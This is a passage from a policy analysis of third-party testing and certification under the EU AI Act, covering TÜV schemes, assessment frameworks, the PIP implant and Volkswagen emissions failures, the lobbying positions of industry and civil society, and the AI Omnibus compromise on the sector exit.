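In 2024 Weindauer and von Janowski acknowledged that many areas still lacked proven procedures, metrics and benchmarks, and that research on testing general-purpose AI was at an early stage. Tools exist for parts of the testing. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) lists Singapore's AI Verify, which combines automated tests with checks of a company's procedures, and COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks derived from regulation.

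TÜV AI.Lab developed the test procedures behind the TÜV organisations' voluntary certificate. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes the certificate's three forms, which companies can choose separately. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, testers assess the risks of a particular use and check documents and premises to see how the provider limits those risks. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected inputs.

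Only the description of AI Assurance clearly includes tests of the system's behaviour, so a buyer who sees a TÜV certificate will need to know which one it is. Hesse reports that in late November the organisations still intended to incorporate lessons from the pilot projects into the final criteria. The certificates do not replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires for a high-risk system.

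Other testing companies offer their own schemes. In September 2026 TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, a software research centre and the University of Linz, advertised a certification already available to companies, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) bases its requirements on the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. TÜV SÜD has a mark for low-risk AI, such as robots that coordinate their routes through a factory. Its tests cover areas including robustness, data handling, energy efficiency and functional safety, as Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* reports. AI certificates do not yet have a common meaning like that of the German car inspection sticker, which is based on the same legal criteria whichever company does the inspection.

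The MISSION KI quality standard may help the provider of an AI office assistant show that the assistant works reliably. The standard concentrates on AI below the high-risk threshold, so applying it does not show that a recruitment system meets the Act's requirements. Testers are also developing more specialised methods. For example, Fraunhofer IAIS is building software for a technology corporation to detect and reduce bias in the text used to train language models.

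Researchers at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden have made a more detailed attempt to turn the Act into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's obligations into 11 groups and assigns specific checks to each. It distinguishes controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure behaviour, and records whether each check concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

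All seven checks for human oversight are controls. An assessor confirms, for instance, that a person can take over from the system at any time, but the list includes no experiment to test whether people notice errors and intervene soon enough. For fairness, the assessor verifies that the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but the framework does not say which metric to use or what result is acceptable. The recruitment system with a ratio of 0.70 could therefore satisfy this check.

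Buscemi and colleagues worked with a Swedish manufacturer to apply their framework to software that detects cyberattacks on a car's internal network. Engineers tested early versions under heavy simulated network traffic and with artificial attacks. When a result is uncertain, the software alerts a person to verify it. Other entries in the assessment are still instructions, such as to document the detection rate and the response time under heavy traffic. The paper gives no measured detection rate or pass mark, so it shows how to organise an assessment but not whether the software is good enough.

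The case also differs from ordinary car testing. Buscemi and colleagues deliberately left out sector standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of vehicle electronics. They classify the software as high-risk, but the AI Act leaves the requirements for vehicles to vehicle law. They acknowledge that translating the law into technical checks involves judgement and that their general scheme may need adapting to each field.

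### What outside testers missed in breast implants and diesel cars

In a survey of 1,009 people for the TÜV-Verband, 55 percent said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, while 6 percent said they would most trust the manufacturers. But outside testing has failed badly in established industries. Two well-known failures show how a manufacturer can deceive an examiner, though they can't show how often testing fails, because a faulty product that a tester stops before sale rarely makes the news.

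The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, now one of the lab's owners, was PIP's notified body and certified its quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants examined. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons had implanted PIP's products in hundreds of thousands of women. A French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

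A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the deception. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the patient's claim that year, but in 2020 it ruled in another case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

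The EU's later Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Annex VII of the AI Act does not require unannounced visits. AI testers have an easier task in one respect, because they can compare the digital fingerprints of the model in use and the model they examined, provided they have access to both. Identical fingerprints would rule out a secret substitution of the kind PIP carried out.

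Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests that did not reproduce road driving. Laboratories ran sample cars through a fixed driving cycle on rollers and measured the exhaust. Volkswagen's software detected this cycle and switched to a mode that kept nitrogen oxides within the limit. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The approval tests did not cover the engine software.

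Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by testing cars on the road with portable equipment, and Volkswagen admitted the manipulation in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. They had passed European type approval and EPA certification, so official checks before sale had failed in Europe and the United States. The KBA ordered a recall in Germany. In 2020, the Federal Court of Justice held Volkswagen liable to a buyer for deliberate deception, and the European Court of Justice ruled that software of this kind was illegal.

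The outsiders who exposed PIP and Volkswagen were not examiners hired by the manufacturer to approve its product. This supports independent scrutiny but raises doubts about a single assessment before sale. The EU responded to the diesel scandal by adding on-road emissions tests. It also now requires national authorities to check vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. An equivalent check for a recruitment system would take applications the provider had never seen and run them through the version employers use.

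## How have industry and civil society responded?

German industry associations object that outside testing is expensive and slow, and that it repeats checks product law already requires. Civil-society groups joined the TÜV organisations in opposing the sector exit, but their own demands mostly concern public authorities and the rights of people affected by AI. These responses address third-party assessment in general or the AI Act as a whole, and none mentions Weindauer.

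ZVEI, the association of the German electrical and digital industry, came closest to replying in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), a question-and-answer paper. In it, ZVEI denies that a sector exit would leave a regulatory vacuum, a risk TÜV AI.Lab had warned of a month earlier, but does not mention the lab.

### Cost and delay

According to ZVEI, the Commission expects up to €319,000 in additional compliance costs per high-risk product. If the manufacturer can build on existing procedures such as risk management, the estimate falls to between €23,850 and €40,400. ZVEI believes the real costs are higher and points out that industrial AI sells in small numbers. A cost of €40,400 adds €808 to the price of each machine if the manufacturer sells 50, but only 81 cents to each of 50,000 consumer devices.

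These figures cover compliance with the Act as a whole, and a provider has to do most of that work under internal control too. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, has to document it and measure its accuracy whoever checks the result. ZVEI does not separate out the tester's fee or the cost of waiting for a certificate, which matter most for Weindauer's proposal. The association also puts the cost of the current system at €30 billion over five years without showing its calculation. To reach that total, about 743,000 high-risk products would be needed at a one-off cost of €40,400 each, or about 94,000 at €319,000 each.

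As an example of delays, ZVEI cites the Medical Device Regulation, which it says led to longer certification times and sharply higher costs. ZVEI gives no numbers, but the Commission published some in January 2023, when it proposed giving manufacturers more time. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The Commission blamed poorly prepared manufacturers as well as a shortage of testing capacity. Still, the episode is a serious warning, because the AI Act also imposes new requirements on manufacturers and testers at the same time.

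In *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus*, the digital economy association BVDW raised a narrower concern about the assessments that the AI Office is to organise before certain systems go on sale (Kuberzig, 2025). It warned that these would add cost and delay because the Commission had not yet set procedures, deadlines or fees.

The testing organisations TÜV-Verband, TÜV AI.Lab and DEKRA argued that leaving the AI Act would cost companies more in an open letter of 11 March 2026, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung*, which six other organisations also signed. They predicted that separate rules for each sector would bring different standards, timetables and test procedures. The letter contains no cost estimates and does not discuss the price of an outside test.

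### Too few notified bodies

In October 2025, ZVEI's *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* criticised the draft German implementing law for setting no deadline for designating conformity assessment bodies. Citing experience with medical devices, the association said enough bodies were unlikely to be ready in time and predicted a considerable bottleneck for products with AI. It asked for 24 months between the publication of harmonised standards and the start of the obligations.

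DIHK, the national organisation of the chambers of commerce, raised the same problem in March 2026. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) warned that late designation could delay certificates for regulated products and the outside tests required for biometric systems. DIHK wanted the law passed quickly and a public, up-to-date list of the designated bodies, but it did not ask the government to drop the tests.

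The testers largely agree that there is a problem. In its lobby register entry on the AI Omnibus, TÜV-Verband calls for quickly building up testing and supervisory structures and says simplification must not reduce protection. The AI Omnibus's transitional arrangement for existing testers has since eased the problem somewhat.

ZVEI wants to reduce demand for testers instead. As long as AI standards are missing, some manufacturers that could otherwise assess their own products have to use a notified body. In its April 2026 paper, ZVEI argues that this raises costs without automatically making products safer, and that moving the AI requirements into sector law would make self-assessment possible again. Like the TÜV organisations, ZVEI does not compare self-assessed products with independently tested ones.

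### Double regulation

ZVEI also claims that manufacturers must carry out two separate conformity assessments for one product. This overstates the problem, because under Article 43 the product's own assessment procedure also covers the AI requirements. ZVEI acknowledges later in the paper that manufacturers can combine the procedures, but argues that many assessment bodies do not yet have the necessary designation.

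Its better point is that the two sets of requirements overlap and sometimes clash. For instance, the AI Act and medical device law define a substantial change to a product differently. ZVEI also contrasts the Act's aim of minimising risk with medical device law's weighing of risks against benefits.

Companies described similar difficulties in research for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a white paper by Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They selected people to capture a range of views, so the results show what companies complain about but not how common each complaint is.

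Julia Hoxha, head of the health technology company Zana Technologies, said the Medical Device Regulation had already moved most digital health products into classes that need a notified body. She feared redundant assessments unless compliance with that regulation also satisfied the AI Act. The online bank N26 saw an overlap of about 90 percent between the Act's conformity assessment and a section of Germany's risk management rules for banks. Its complaint is more about duplicated paperwork than outside testing, because providers of credit scoring systems assess themselves under the AI Act.

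The participants did not agree on a remedy. Hacker and colleagues list both voluntary compliance with self-assessment and a certificate-based approach among the proposals they heard.

The white paper recommends the sector exit for most products, but any sector law that legislators had not updated for AI by 2 August 2028 would come back under the Act's direct requirements. This fallback would have limited the gap of several years that TÜV AI.Lab feared, though manufacturers would have had to prepare without knowing which rules would apply.

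One co-author, the lawyer Robert Kilian, has ties to both the AI industry and AI testing. He sits on the board of the German AI association (KI Bundesverband), which supported the white paper, and has headed CertifAI, an AI testing company founded by DEKRA and PwC Germany. In his March 2026 statement to the Bundestag, he gave his job as chief legal officer of Noxtua AG and did not mention CertifAI. He supports the sector exit, so his position does not fit a simple division between testers who want the Act and companies that want to avoid it.

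In their open letter, the testers propose clear guidelines on how the AI Act and product laws fit together. Guidelines could settle many doubts about which document satisfies which law, but if the AI Act contradicts a product law, legislators would have to change one of them.

### The burden on small firms

KI Bundesverband complains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller companies. Kilian (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, told the Bundestag that many affected companies have neither a large compliance budget nor a legal department. About 35 technical standards were in preparation, and he said licences for a full set often cost several thousand euros or more. Self-assessment would not avoid this cost, because a company that tests its own system also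 needs the standards.

Staff are another cost. Hoxha said a start-up working on high-risk devices had to hire a regulatory officer from the first day, alongside its technical chief. A large manufacturer can spread that salary over dozens of products.

Some industry proposals would make outside assessment cheaper. ZVEI asked for public money to help small firms pay for it. Kilian proposed that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, should offer participants free guidance until they complete a conformity assessment. The Act already requires lower assessment fees for small providers, in proportion to their size.

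DIHK wants companies to be able to comply without expensive outside advice, but it also reports that some see an opportunity in an internationally respected seal for AI made in Germany or Europe. This is close to the TÜV-Verband's commercial argument.

Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment company Empion told Hacker and colleagues about a different disadvantage. She said companies that take the Act seriously spend heavily on complying, while others ignore it because no authority enforces it yet. A compulsory certificate would be harder to ignore than a declaration the provider signs itself, so conscientious small firms might gain from outside testing if they could afford it. The open letter does not make this argument. It says that a patchwork of sector rules would burden small firms most.

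### What civil-society groups want

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that examines automated decisions, signed the open letter with the testing companies, as did ALLAI, ForHumanity, the Open Knowledge Foundation, The Future Society and the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University. In the letter, the signatories defend one set of requirements for all high-risk AI, including rules on data quality and human oversight. They do not ask there for outside testing of more systems, so their signatures do not show support for Weindauer's main demand.

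In the same month, Sombetzki (2026) told the Bundestag on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, that data protection authorities should supervise high-risk AI in areas such as policing, migration and the courts. The government's bill gave this task to a chamber of the Federal Network Agency's president and two vice-presidents. Sombetzki objected that the government has the final say on who holds these posts, and doubted that all three would have the necessary expertise.

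She also called for an effective complaints system, a compulsory register of AI used by federal authorities, and an advisory board with civil society members and the right to question the authorities that designate testers. In her main recommendations, she neither asked for private testers nor criticised them.

In November 2021, the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and more than 100 other groups asked the EU to require organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights, and to give affected people a right to complain. The final Act includes limited versions of both.

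These demands serve a different purpose from testing a system before sale. For example, a job centre might use software to decide who gets a place on a training course. A notified body could measure whether the software's predictions are accurate. A fundamental-rights assessment would examine how the job centre's use of those predictions affects the people it turns away, and a right to complain would help those people challenge the system later.

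Civil-society interviewees told Hacker and colleagues that very little of the documentation the Act requires becomes public. Private testing would not solve this, because notified bodies have to keep what they learn confidential. A rejected applicant could learn from a certificate that someone had examined the software, but not what the examiner found.

Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brings civil-rights cases to court, said simplification was often "more of a cover for dismantling regulation". Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie wanted the EU to enforce the Act before changing it.

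The consumer federation vzbv did not sign the open letter. It can act after a product has reached the market, because consumer associations can enforce the AI Act through representative actions. If a provider's breach harms many consumers, vzbv can sue the provider without waiting for each of them to do so.

### The testers' commercial interest

The TÜV companies would sell the tests they call for, and they also pay to influence the rules. Their association reported spending between €1,120,001 and €1,130,000 on lobbying in 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's public register (Lobbyregister, *TÜV-Verband e.V*, 2026). Two of the lab's owners file their own entries. TÜV SÜD reported €390,001 to €400,000 (Lobbyregister, *TÜV SÜD AG*, 2026), and TÜV Rheinland reported €300,001 to €310,000 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

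Together that is about €1.8 million, which may include some double counting if the companies included their membership fees. The sums cover all the three organisations' lobbying, from vehicle inspection to cybersecurity, and do not show how much they spent on AI.

According to the register, the TÜV-Verband sent an 11-page statement on the AI Omnibus to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four ministries in February 2026, and sent the open letter to the same recipients in March. TÜV Rheinland registered its own lobbying on the AI Omnibus in June, with a description identical to the TÜV-Verband's. The company's entry even states what the TÜV-Verband wants, so the two entries don't represent independent judgements.

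The testers' financial interest is a good reason to discount their surveys and unsupported claims. It matters less for claims that others can check. For example, anyone can read the product laws to verify the lab's finding that most of them contain no requirements specific to AI.

Opponents of third-party testing also have money at stake, because ZVEI's members would pay for the tests. ZVEI says 48 industry associations supported the sector exit, but the number adds little to the case for it if they all represent companies that would save money.

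The AI Act includes rules meant to limit the conflict of interest in individual assessments. Notified bodies may not do consultancy that could compromise their independence, and they must carry liability insurance unless their member state assumes the liability. A provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient examiner. The designating authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence.

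However, the provider still chooses and pays its assessor. The independence rules also do not cover lobbying, so a testing company can comply with them fully and still campaign for a law that requires more assessments.

### How the dispute over the sector exit ended

The European Parliament adopted the sector exit as its position on 26 March 2026. ZVEI and the Federation of German Industries both supported it. In *Digital Fitness Check*, the Federation asks the EU to integrate the high-risk requirements for products into sector law. The German government sided with industry against the country's best-known testing companies. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives he would push for a lighter regulatory burden on AI.

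The Council, which represents the member states, resisted. The law firm Matheson writes in *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the Council echoed civil-society groups' concern that sector laws do not adequately address the risks of AI. The disagreement halted negotiations about a week before the 7 May deal. Agence Europe quotes Parliament's lead negotiator, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, as saying that Parliament had wanted to transfer 12 laws. The Council agreed to transfer only the law on machinery.

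The Department for the Economy's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prepared for the Northern Ireland Assembly, explains that the Commission's replacement requirements for machinery must reflect the AI Act's main obligations, including those on risk management, data, documentation and incident reporting. A British *Explanatory Memorandum* adds that the existing assessment routes remain. The third-party tests that machinery law itself requires therefore continue.

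For the other products, the legislators agreed on a weaker compromise. The Commission can adopt further legal acts to limit the AI Act's application where a sector law has equivalent requirements for AI. In *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected these acts by August 2027. A separate change could still remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. ZVEI notes that the Commission has proposed moving them to the same section of Annex I as machinery. Notified bodies would continue to assess many of these devices, but under medical device law alone.

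The AI Omnibus slightly narrowed the range of products that need third-party assessment under the AI Act by removing machinery and tightening the definition of a safety component. It made the assessment of the remaining products more thorough by adding quality management. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards that does not sell tests, had welcomed this addition in *Digital Omnibus zu KI* (2026).

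The TÜV organisations thus kept most products under the Act but gained no new group of Annex III systems to test.
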